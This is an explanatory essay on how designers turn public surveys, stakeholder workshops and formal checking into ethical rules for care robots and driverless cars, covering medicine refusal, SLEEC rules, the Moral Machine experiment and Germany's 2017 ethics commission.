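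The survey produced clear answers mainly for harsh responses to mild illnesses and mild responses to severe ones. It did not produce a rule for the hardest cases, in which a severe illness might justify strong interference. Migraine is missing from the last column because it falls between the four mildest illnesses, which the fifth rule covers, and the three most severe, about which Vanderelst and Willems reported disagreement.

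### From answers to rules

Vanderelst and Willems asked people what the robot may do, but two of the rules are about what it must do. Respondents found it very acceptable to ask Annie again, and the researchers concluded that the robot should always ask again. This doesn't follow, because someone who thinks a nurse may ask twice can also think she may ask only once. The fourth rule has the same problem, since it turns permission to tell the doctor into a duty. The other three rules are safer in this respect, because if people consider an action impermissible, the robot should not do it.

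Some rules are also broader than the questions they are based on. Respondents rejected restraining Annie to give her medicine by force, but the second rule forbids the robot to restrain anyone for any reason. It would stop a robot from holding back a confused patient about to walk into traffic, and nobody had asked the respondents about such a case.

People may accept force in other situations. Wasielewska (2021), in *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots*, asked 40 Polish students about a robot that is bringing an elderly man his medicine when a gang tries to steal it. The robot hits one attacker and pushes another. Most of them approved, usually because the robot was defending itself and its patient. The group was small, with an average age of 21, but their answers show why a rule that contains "never" should name the situation it covers.

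Another weakness is that Vanderelst and Willems set no cut-off for how much agreement a rule needed, although they wanted rules that respondents accepted almost unanimously. If 75% is enough, as many as 55 of the 223 respondents could object to a rule. If a patient, her daughter and her doctor each independently have a 75% chance of approving of it, the chance that all three approve is 42%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because relatives often think alike, but the robot would still face objections in many homes.

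Whether even universal approval could justify a rule is a separate question. A designer can at least check whether the answers stay the same when researchers ask other people or ask in a different way.

The prohibition on forced medication has the strongest support. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, describes interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. The interviewer read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and a sense of unpleasantness, and many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. A few who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything.

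The same team ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. Participants judged forcing medication on a patient more harshly when a robot did it than when a human nurse did. In the first experiment, they judged the robot and the human equally when either respected the patient's refusal. But in that experiment's story, the nurse knew that the medicine was not absolutely necessary, which makes force harder to defend.

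When a robot puts milder pressure on someone, people's judgements depend on what they are asked to rate. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, gave 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, a story about a mentally competent patient who refuses an unpleasant medicine. A nurse or robot called Lena either respects the decision or tells the patient she will have to take the medicine. Respecting the decision scored 5.16 out of 7 for moral acceptance, against 4.54 for overruling it. But participants rated the Lena who overruled the patient as slightly more competent and trustworthy. A company could therefore end up with a different rule depending on whether it asked people which robot they would trust or which behaviour was acceptable.

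### What the list of actions left out

A survey can only test actions its designers thought of. Vanderelst and Willems, for example, let the robot ask Annie again but not ask why she was refusing.

When someone refuses medicine, human carers usually start by asking why. For *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten care workers, nine residents and seven relatives in Australia. The workers first asked for a reason and explained what the medicine was for. One resident had refused a medicine because temporary staff had brought the wrong one. Another man sometimes skipped his diuretic before going out so that he would not need the toilet all day. A robot that only repeated its request would not learn either reason.

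If the resident still refused, workers commonly offered the medicine up to three times, partly because some residents forgot that they had refused. An engineer could program a limit of three offers, but could not tell from "always ask again" when the robot should stop. Some workers also told small lies, such as that a relative had paid for the medicine, or secretly crushed it into yoghurt. Vanderelst and Willems's respondents had no chance to approve or reject either practice.

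Care workers and residents in the interviews treated whether the patient understands her decision as the main consideration, as MedEthEx did, but Annie's story leaves this out. Respondents who permitted pressure in the schizophrenia case may have assumed that she was too ill to decide, while others may have imagined a well-informed woman who disliked the side effects. These respondents could seem to disagree about what the robot may do when they were judging different patients.

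Instead of surveying people, a designer might copy the rules that already govern nurses. *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent* (2024) supports this approach. It reports that people rate a robot's actions as only slightly less ethical than a human's, though the difference depends on the scenario, and concludes that designers can derive rules for robots from existing guidelines for people. The Finnish experiments suggest an exception for the use of force. The designer would also have to copy the written guidelines rather than what carers do, because a robot that learned from carers might hide tablets in yoghurt.

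### Training a robot on people's answers

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that involves the public and specialists in decisions about robots, used people's answers differently. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes the initiative's pilot study of a mail-delivery robot that needs to use a lift. The study's 12 scenarios vary whether the mail is urgent, whether the person the robot meets is waiting for the lift or already in it, and whether that person is carrying nothing, carrying heavy items or using a wheelchair.

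Eight people ranked four possible behaviours in each scenario. The robot could let the person go first, do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain that its delivery was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The researchers worked out which behaviours the group found most and least appropriate. They trained a program by reinforcement learning, giving the largest reward for the most appropriate behaviour and the largest penalty for the least appropriate. After enough attempts, the program chose the group's top choice every time. The researchers then programmed a PR2, a large robot with two arms, to recognize which scenario it was in and respond accordingly.

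The answers amounted to two rules. If the mail is urgent, the robot should explain this and ask whether the person is in a hurry. If the mail isn't urgent, the robot should let the person go first. The rules were the same whether or not the person was using a wheelchair. An engineer could easily have written them by hand, so machine learning added little here. It might help with thousands of scenarios, where the program would have to extend people's answers to situations nobody had ranked, but an inspector would then find it harder to see what the robot had learned.

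Ranking also hides disagreement. In the survey about Annie, respondents could reject an action, so an even split showed the designers that they had no rule. In the lift study, some behaviour had to come first in every scenario, even if half the group disliked it. If a designer used this method for a patient with severe depression, the robot would always have an instruction to follow, but nobody could tell from its behaviour that people were divided over it. With only eight people, one changed ranking could also alter the result.

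The most useful finding is that people wanted the robot to talk before acting on an urgent task. For a care robot, that means asking the patient why she doesn't want the tablet.

### Would people agree more about a real robot?

Vanderelst and Willems accept that agreement in their survey was limited but still consider the method promising. A response usually costs less than a dollar, and a survey takes about a day. People judge the robot's actions directly, so humans keep control over the rules, and the rules are explicit before anyone programs them.

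The method is transparent, since an outsider can read the fourth rule and object that it turns permission into duty. It is also inexpensive, so a designer could correct many of the survey's faults by running it again with a clearer story and more options. The claim about human control is weaker, because the researchers chose the actions and the respondents could only react to them.

Vanderelst and Willems also expect people to agree more when researchers ask about a real robot in a specific setting, because people won't have to guess what it is like. They point out that most Europeans in one survey wanted to ban robots from care, while studies of robots already in use generally found positive attitudes. But people who like a robot can still disagree about what it may do, such as whether it may text their doctor.

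Later studies have not repeated the survey with a real care robot, but several give indirect evidence. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a robot designed to remind nursing home residents about therapy sessions and take them there. They consulted five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders, and demonstrated an actual robot to some residents.

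Every group put the residents' autonomy above care, although the carers made an exception for safety. But if a resident refused to go, every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident before accepting the refusal. The groups disagreed about what the robot should do even though they agreed on the general value. If a designer counted everyone's answers together, the 18 other participants could outvote the five residents, whom the robot would be trying to persuade.

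Zhong and Schmiedel also summarize an earlier study in which Kim and others gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignores a robot's medicine reminders, but disagreed about a robot that films someone in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff wanted it to stop when the person asked, while caregivers considered the monitoring part of their duty. The study led to a redesign in which the robot would analyse the movement of people's joints without storing the pictures. Designers can sometimes avoid a disagreement by changing the technology instead of deciding who is right.

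*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) had 53 people try a working system that recognizes medicines, gives reminders and records doses. The system does part of a care robot's job, though it is not a robot. In one version, users had to confirm each record. In another, the system recorded doses automatically but users could undo the entry, and the third was fully automatic. Users found the third version less disruptive but gave it lower ratings for autonomy, trust and dignity. This supports a definite rule, that the system should let people correct what it records.

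However, the 11 older adults interviewed differed clearly, depending partly on their privacy concerns and how vulnerable they felt. A concrete system therefore did not remove the disagreement. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes the same pattern in care generally, where some people feel safer when a device monitors them and others refuse monitoring even when it could help.

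People agree more easily about which tasks a robot should do. In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, participants welcomed medicine reminders but strongly opposed robots that feed or bathe people. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), participants stressed that human caregivers should always be responsible for decisions that affect patients' health. This doesn't settle the medicine-refusal case, because a robot that hands the decision to a caregiver still reveals the refusal.

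Sometimes a group agrees completely and still provides no rule for the robot. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* reports that the caregivers unanimously opposed using robots to look after their relatives. A survey that asks only which actions are permissible cannot record that answer. Patients and families can also want different things. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes a warning by Jenkins and Draper that a robot can worsen serious tensions between older people and their carers.

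These studies support only part of what Vanderelst and Willems expected. Describing a specific setting helps people agree on a robot's tasks and on some features of its design. They still disagree about privacy and persuasion because their own views differ, not only because the scenario leaves out details.

Designers can let each patient settle some of those differences, as Vanderelst and Willems suggested in 2016. In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, 475 nursing students rated the idea of letting users customize the robot 4.4 out of 5 on average. Students who worked in care were more willing to see the robot as a companion or assistant, but both groups gave customization the same score. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, about a robot already on the market, also warns against treating older adults as if they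 were all alike.

For the patient who refuses her tablet, the designer could permanently prohibit the robot from using force and let her choose beforehand whom it may tell. But somebody has to decide who controls that setting. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative in which people's answers depended on who owned the robot. If the patient's daughter bought the robot, she may expect to receive its messages even if her mother has turned them off.

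## How do stakeholders and engineers turn principles into checked rules?

A designer could settle who may turn off the robot's messages by having the patient, her daughter, her doctor, a lawyer and an engineer write the rule together, rather than surveying people one at a time about actions that somebody else has listed. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this. The results are called SLEEC rules because they draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The procedure starts from principles, as top-down approaches do, but people who know the setting decide what each principle requires there. Later researchers added software that checks whether the finished rules contradict each other.

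### From "privacy" to a pair of curtains

Townsend and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The group first picks the principles that matter for this job, drawing on Ross's duties, medical ethics, professional codes and the law. These principles include autonomy, privacy and non-maleficence.

A robot can't detect autonomy or privacy, so the group finds a more concrete proxy for each principle. Consent stands in for autonomy, and not being seen undressed stands in for one part of privacy. Roboticists list what the robot can sense and do, and the group matches the proxies to these capabilities. For example, a robot that recognizes speech can register consent, and one that controls the curtains can protect privacy or violate it.

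The group then writes a simple rule, looks for ways it could go wrong, and adds "unless" clauses, or defeaters. In the first version of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, which respects her autonomy. This could expose her if she is undressed, so the group adds that the robot then refuses and explains why. A refusal might upset her badly, so the group adds that if she is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all. The group repeats this until another round seems unlikely to make anyone more confident in the rule.

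Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy covers only part of its principle. A patient may consent, for example, just because she is tired of being asked. Some of their rules also remain vague. One requires the robot to collect only the minimum personal information, so an engineer has to decide what the minimum is.

The law can add rules that neither stakeholders nor engineers would have suggested. A 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act would have required systems that recognize emotions to tell their users so. The curtain rule works only if the robot can recognize distress, so including that one defeater could create a legal duty to inform the user. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) restates the method and lists the documents that should inform a home robot's rules. They include the AI Act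 and the EU's data protection regulation, which are binding, as well as technical standards and the ethical principles of UNESCO and the OECD. Few of these documents contain anything an engineer could implement directly. For example, UNESCO's principles include human oversight, but someone has to work out what that means for a robot that helps a person dress. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that developers share collections of rules for each type of application.

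### What "unless" means to a computer

A rule that seems clear in English can still have two meanings in a program. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the curtain rule into logic. When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, there are three cases:

- If she is dressed, the robot opens them.
- If she is undressed and not highly distressed, it keeps them closed and explains why.
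- If she is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them.

In this translation, a defeater counts only if all the earlier ones apply too. That makes no difference in the curtain example, but it can in longer rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the same translation for a robot that supervises exercises for patients with diabetes. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she would like to do. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

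Suppose a patient stops early because her knee hurts. The robot has not encouraged her yet, so the clause about physical problems doesn't count, and the robot urges her to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. But in the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last defeater whose condition is true seems to take effect whether or not the earlier ones apply, so the robot would alert the nurse immediately. A physiotherapist who approved the English sentence might not know which behaviour she was approving. Showing her the separate cases, as in the list above, would be a simple precaution.

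### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the whole process with ALMI, a research project that built a prototype home robot, with wheels and an arm, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose the robot's two tasks, which are helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire.

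The process has five stages. The team lists the robot's capabilities, writes the rules with stakeholders, checks the rules for faults, builds them into the robot, and verifies that the design obeys them. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may return to an earlier one. While writing the rules, the team may also find that the robot needs new capabilities. In this case, thinking about autonomy led the researchers to add a way to check whether a person who has fallen agrees to a call for help.

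These are three of the rules, in plain English:

- **R1:** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is busy, in which case remind her later.
- **R2:** If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** If someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but R2 and R3 can conflict. In the paper, the table of rules sets the ban in R3 at four minutes, while the text describes it as three. This timeline uses the table's figure:

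| Minutes after the fall | Event | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot finds the user on the floor, and she refuses help | R3 bans emergency calls until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by minute 3, but R3 still bans it |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire call passes | The robot has broken R2, or it has called and broken R3 |
| 4 | The ban ends | The robot may call, a minute late |

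The user refused help with a fall, and her refusal blocks the call about the fire, partly because the robot has only one action for both emergencies. If it could call an ambulance and the fire brigade separately, refusing one would not block the other.

R3 has another fault, which doesn't involve a fire. An unconscious person can't consent, so the robot treats her silence as a refusal. That refusal bans it from calling for the whole period in which R3 would otherwise require a call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never summon help for her. With the table's figure, however, the ban ends after four minutes, though no rule then requires the robot to call.

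They repair both faults with a new version of the rule:

- **R3′:** If someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she is responsive and does not agree, in which case do not call for 1 minute.

The robot now needs a way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. This is a clear improvement for an unconscious user. It helps less when the user is awake but concussed, because she may be able to answer without understanding the situation.

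The shorter ban also affects a user who is fine and wants to be left alone. R3 stopped the robot from calling an ambulance for four minutes after she refused, but R3′ reduces this to one minute, after which the robot could call without breaking any of these rules. The team presents the change as a way to remove a conflict, but it is also an ethical choice about how long a refusal should count, and the people who wrote R3 should have a say in it.

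The ban could have been longer than one minute, since any ban shorter than two minutes leaves time for the fire call if the fall comes first. A better repair would add to R3 that the ban ends if the smoke alarm sounds. The user would keep her four minutes, and the robot could report a fire at once. Calinescu and colleagues do let the smoke alarm override a refusal when they describe how the finished robot would run, but the rules do not include that priority.

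The one-minute ban can also conflict with R2 when the fire starts before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds and the robot delays the fire call to finish another task, as R2 allows. If the user falls 90 seconds after the alarm and refuses help, the robot has 30 seconds left to make the fire call but is banned from calling for the next 60.

Even when the rules don't conflict, a robot can break them by acting too slowly. In the last stage, software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which engineers had accidentally let the robot carry on with its current task before responding to an emergency. The software found a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and took five minutes to call for help. R3 allows only four, so the engineers would have to change the design.

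### What the checking software can find

One type of checker compares rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundant rules. It found the clash between R2 and R3. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents another type, which examines the whole set of rules together. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool based on this method that can also detect when a set of rules is too restrictive, meaning it prevents something the robot is supposed to do, or insufficient, meaning it permits something the robot must not do.

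The software can find these two faults only if people have specified what the robot is for and what it must avoid. It could detect the problem with the unconscious user because helping such a person was part of the robot's purpose. If nobody has specified that the robot must not tell the daughter about a refused tablet against the patient's wishes, the software will not report rules that allow this.

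The results are also hard for a nurse or a lawyer to use, because a checker may report a conflict as a string of event names and clock ticks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) use a language model to explain the conflict in ordinary English and suggest two repairs. They tested this with two small groups that included experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to fix four faults in one set of rules with the model's help, then another 25 minutes to fix four faults in a different set without it.

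| Rules | Faults fixed without the model | Faults fixed with the model | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI home robot | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes |
| Forest-monitoring drone | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes |

The benefit seems real, though two groups are too few to show how large it is. Participants found the explanations useful but had some trouble with suggestions that broke the grammar of the rule language.

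The study measured whether the groups removed the faults and how fast, not whether the new rules were better for the user. The model can suggest removing a rule as a repair. Deleting the smoke alarm rule, for example, would end its conflict with R3, and the rules would pass the check. A group should therefore treat each suggested repair as an ethical proposal and ask who would be worse off under it.

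Language models can also help before the checking starts. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to find connections in meaning between a robot's capabilities, which makes the analysis more accurate. For example, a checker that treats "phone the doctor" and "keep the refusal private" as unrelated actions would not detect a conflict between rules that require them.

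### The method applied to a refusal of medicine

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. They map the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram that psychologists use to break a decision into steps. The robot handles the routine steps, such as noticing that a dose is due and that the user has refused it. People decide beforehand whether the user's autonomy or preventing harm should come first.

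In their example, this depends on whether the medicine is critical to her health. If it isn't, autonomy comes first, and if it is, preventing harm does. Defeaters then adjust the response according to how urgent the medicine is or how often she has refused it. The team wrote each rule in English and then in a formal language that a robot can process, but the two versions don't match:

| Type of medicine | Rule in English | Rule in the formal language |
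|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency (such as an inhaler) | Administer it and call support immediately | Do so within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then administer it and call support | Do so within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then administer it and call support | Do so at any time within 2 hours |
| Not critical (such as a vitamin) | Accept the refusal and count it, but call support after 10 in a row | Count the refusal, but call support once the count reaches 10 |

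A patient who refuses a medicine of medium urgency would have two hours to reconsider under the rule written in English and one minute under its formal version. A conflict checker wouldn't detect this mismatch because it checks only the formal version, so a person has to compare the two.

The bigger problem is that the rules don't define "administer" for a patient who refuses. If it includes force, it contradicts the strongest finding from the surveys. If it means offering the medicine again, the rules don't specify what happens when she refuses again. For critical medicines, urgency affects only the timing of the robot's action. No defeater lets the refusal stand, even if the patient fully understands the risk, whereas MedEthEx would accept an informed refusal.

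The robot's response depends heavily on whether a medicine is "critical", which the formal rules treat as either true or false. The paper's examples, such as insulin and vitamins, are mostly clear, but the tablet for the patient whose illness would last a painful week falls somewhere between them. If the designer marks it as critical, the robot will administer it and call support within about two hours. Otherwise, nobody will learn of her refusals until she has refused ten times in a row. A scale of severity, like the disability weights in the survey about Annie, would at least avoid such a sudden change in the robot's response.

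Townsend and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case and leave interviews with stakeholders to future work. Their rules demonstrate the notation well, but no patients or nurses helped write them, so the rules don't yet have the authority that consultation is supposed to give.

### Adapting the rules to one user

The people who write the rules will rarely include the person who ends up living with the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues built a system that could help, because it keeps the ethical rules separate from the robot's main program and lets operators upload a new set while the robot is running. The system monitors the situation, determines which rule applies and sends the robot the matching instruction.

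The team tested the system with nine rules for the exercise robot, including rules about meals and medical data. In 750 tests with randomly simulated conditions, the system always chose the action the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The team also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot. These results show that a robot can follow such rules quickly and reliably, but not that the rules are good. De Sanctis and colleagues discuss adapting rules to individual users but did not test this.

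*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design. Programmers write a separate version of the robot's behaviour for each defeater, and the robot switches between versions as the situation changes. Experts who can't program could then revise the norms without editing the robot's code, though programmers would still have to write any new behaviour.

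Designers can build a preference into the rules if they foresee it. One of the nine rules has the robot encourage a tired patient unless she has said she prefers to exercise in silence. A care robot could have the rule "tell the patient's daughter about a missed dose, unless the patient has asked for secrecy". The checker can examine this rule with and without the request for secrecy, so nobody has to recheck the rules if the patient later changes her mind.

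An unforeseen preference is harder, because it needs a new rule, which may conflict with the old ones. Suppose the daughter asks the robot to phone her whenever her mother skips a meal. Somebody has to decide whether the daughter may add rules, and run the checks again before the robot follows the new one. Calinescu and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation an unsolved problem. The robot would have to detect that a user's norms differ from those it was built for, then change its behaviour without losing the guarantees from the earlier checks.

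### Who takes part, and what if they disagree?

In 2022, Townsend and colleagues recommended inviting a wide range of people, including users, carers, patient groups, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, community leaders and members of the public. In practice, the group can be much narrower. To validate their nine rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics in computer-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules. Their suggestions were useful, and one led to a rule that the robot should ask a patient's permission before leaving her door open in a hot room. But none of the four was a patient who would exercise in that room or a nurse who would answer the robot's alerts.

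The 2025 study names doctors, nurses and carers as the stakeholders for its care robot, although it mentions patients elsewhere. If only professionals wrote the rules, none of them would have a personal interest in keeping a refusal private. Engineers also have more influence than the other participants, because they can reject a proposed rule as technically impossible and few others could challenge them. Calinescu and colleagues want universities to teach engineers about norms and to teach lawyers and other specialists what AI can do, which might reduce this imbalance.

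Nobody can prove that a set of rules is complete. Townsend and colleagues cite Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for every conceivable situation. They would stop when people no longer expect further work to increase their confidence. That is sensible, but a group whose members all think alike will become confident too soon. De Sanctis and colleagues count any robot with incomplete rules as capable of reaching ethically unacceptable states from which it can't recover. By that standard, no robot could be shown to be safe from such states, however many tests it passed.

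The method is weakest when people disagree. Stakeholders are supposed to judge which principle matters most in a given situation, but the 2022 paper doesn't say how to proceed if the patient chooses autonomy and her doctor chooses preventing harm. It warns that discussion may reveal deeper disagreements and accepts "some deep moral conflicts that we may simply have to live with". In the 2025 study, Townsend and colleagues ask stakeholders to use a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. They cite evidence that this leads people to favour whoever is worst off. The thought experiment might make the doctor more sympathetic to the patient, but the two could still disagree about whether being ill for a week is worse than being overruled by a robot.

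Calinescu and colleagues are prepared to cancel the robot if a disagreement can't be resolved, if a necessary capability proves impossible or too expensive, or if removing the troublesome capabilities would leave the robot with no useful purpose. They call cancellation "a positive outcome" because it prevents a robot from violating people's norms and may reveal gaps in regulation or technology.

Engineers rarely write an option to cancel into a development process, and it gives objections real weight. But the power to cancel probably belongs to the company that has paid for the robot, which will be reluctant to use it. And if any lasting disagreement were enough to cancel a project, hardly any care robots would be built, since people disagree even about whether a robot may text a doctor.

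Cancelling may also leave the patient with nobody to remind her about her tablets or call for help when she falls. A group that can't agree on what the robot should do about refusals could cancel only that part. The robot would still cook pasta with her and respond to the smoke alarm, while she, her daughter and her doctor would continue to make the decisions about her medicine.

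## Does wide approval make a robot's rule right?

A set of rules could have stakeholders' unanimous agreement, pass every software check and still be wrong. Suppose 90% of patients, relatives and nurses in a survey approve of a robot that hides tablets in yoghurt. A designer can't infer from this that hiding them is morally permissible, because the survey shows only what people think. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in the 18th century that writers on morality make this kind of move, from "is" to "ought", without explaining it.

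The designer could add the premise that a robot may do whatever 90% of people approve of. But that premise is itself a moral claim, and a second survey couldn't prove it, because even if everybody accepted it, that would only be another fact about what people think. The same objection applies to GenEth, whose verdicts came from ethicists.

One argument that wide approval makes a rule right is that large groups make fewer mistakes than individuals. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) points out that this requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. If the standard is the group's own opinion, the argument is circular. If the standard comes from a moral theory, public approval is only evidence of what that theory recommends, and the designer still has to choose a theory.

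### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, is the largest attempt to find out what people want from a machine. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, or about 17 decisions per person.

In each dilemma, a driverless car is about to crash and will kill one of two groups. The player clicks on the outcome she prefers. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include babies, executives, homeless people and pets. One of the 13 dilemmas in a session is completely random. The other 12 compare the groups by sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number of characters, with two dilemmas for each. The software also varies whether the car has to swerve, whether one group is inside it, and whether the pedestrians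 are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so players almost never see the same one twice.

The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely than older ones to survive. Since the car always saves one group and kills the other, roughly three choices in four favoured the young. This is close to the 75% agreement Vanderelst and Willems reported for many of their answers. Players also showed weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

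Almost 493,000 players answered questions about themselves. No preference reversed when players were grouped by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion, but countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Southern players also cared more about saving women and fit people, and less about putting humans before pets.

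One difference between countries illustrates Hume's point. In countries with greater economic inequality, players gave a bigger advantage to characters of high social status. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a carmaker that followed local opinion, as measured by a survey, would give poor pedestrians the least protection in the countries where they are already worst off.

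### Germany's rule against counting age

A year before these results appeared, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules for driverless cars. The transport minister had appointed its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission.

Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, as most Moral Machine players did. Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" when an accident is unavoidable. It therefore contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment.

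Rule 9 is less clear about numbers. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's explanation starts from a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. But cars are programmed before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is at that time in the interest of everyone, including those who later die. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

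By that test, a car that spared the young would be unacceptable, because it would increase the risk to an 80-year-old whenever she went out. The commission thought it reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest people when several are already in danger, but its members did not reach a consensus and recommended further study.

The German parliament left that question open too. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) explains that Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, but neither requires nor generally prohibits saving the larger group. The law firm CMS also notes in its guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, that the law does not explicitly prohibit comparing the numbers of lives at stake.

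The commission also discussed care robots, as a comparison for cars that give orders to tired drivers. It had no objection to robots that lay out medicine. But if a robot forced patients to take it, supposedly for their own good, they could lose the right to make their own decisions, which the commission thought they must keep. The commission didn't ask patients, but its conclusion matches the survey rule against forced medication. Its objection to "commands that have to be obeyed" is broader than that rule, and would probably cover switching off the television until a patient takes her tablet.

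### What the experimenters wanted

Awad and colleagues did not treat the majority's choices as the right answers. They write that policymakers need not follow public opinion on age, and should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". In their view, public opinion matters because people have to buy driverless cars and tolerate them on the roads. A government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult. The team hoped governments would follow up with inclusive public consultations.

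Used this way, the data predict how people will react to a rule, so Hume's objection doesn't apply. But near the end of their paper, Awad and colleagues go further and describe machine ethics as an opportunity for a community to decide what it believes is right and to make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A community's belief that something is right doesn't make it right, and machines that unerringly follow a mistaken belief may do more harm than people who sometimes ignore it.

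Even the predictions need care, because the players chose to take part and so may not represent their countries. They also knew for certain who would die, as in the trolley puzzle. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) asks whether people took the game seriously and what happened if they got bored halfway through. So Sivill instead used data from a laboratory study in which 201 people completed a series of dilemmas in a virtual car.

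A more basic problem is that people's verdicts can depend on details that a short scenario leaves out. Kirchmair notes that the trolley problem was originally a puzzle about how to explain verdicts, not a way to reach them. Most people accept diverting a trolley towards one person to save five, but not pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Someone who knew only that people prefer saving five to saving one could wrongly conclude that they would accept the push.

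### Whose views count, and how?

Baum argues that a designer can't avoid making moral choices by having a robot follow society's views, because society has no single view to discover. She has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). She can't leave these decisions to the people she consults either, since she must first decide whom to consult. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which in several countries depended on a vote by men.

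The same survey answers can produce different results depending on whose answers count and how they are combined. Suppose a designer asks whether a care robot may tell a relative that a patient has refused a dose, and 3 of 10 patients, 8 of 10 relatives and 14 of 20 professionals say it may.

| Method | Votes in favour | May the robot tell the relative? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, and a simple majority decides | 25 of 40 | Yes |
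| Everyone votes, and a rule needs 75% | 25 of 40 | No rule |
| Only patients vote | 3 of 10 | No |
| Each group has one vote | 2 of 3 | Yes |
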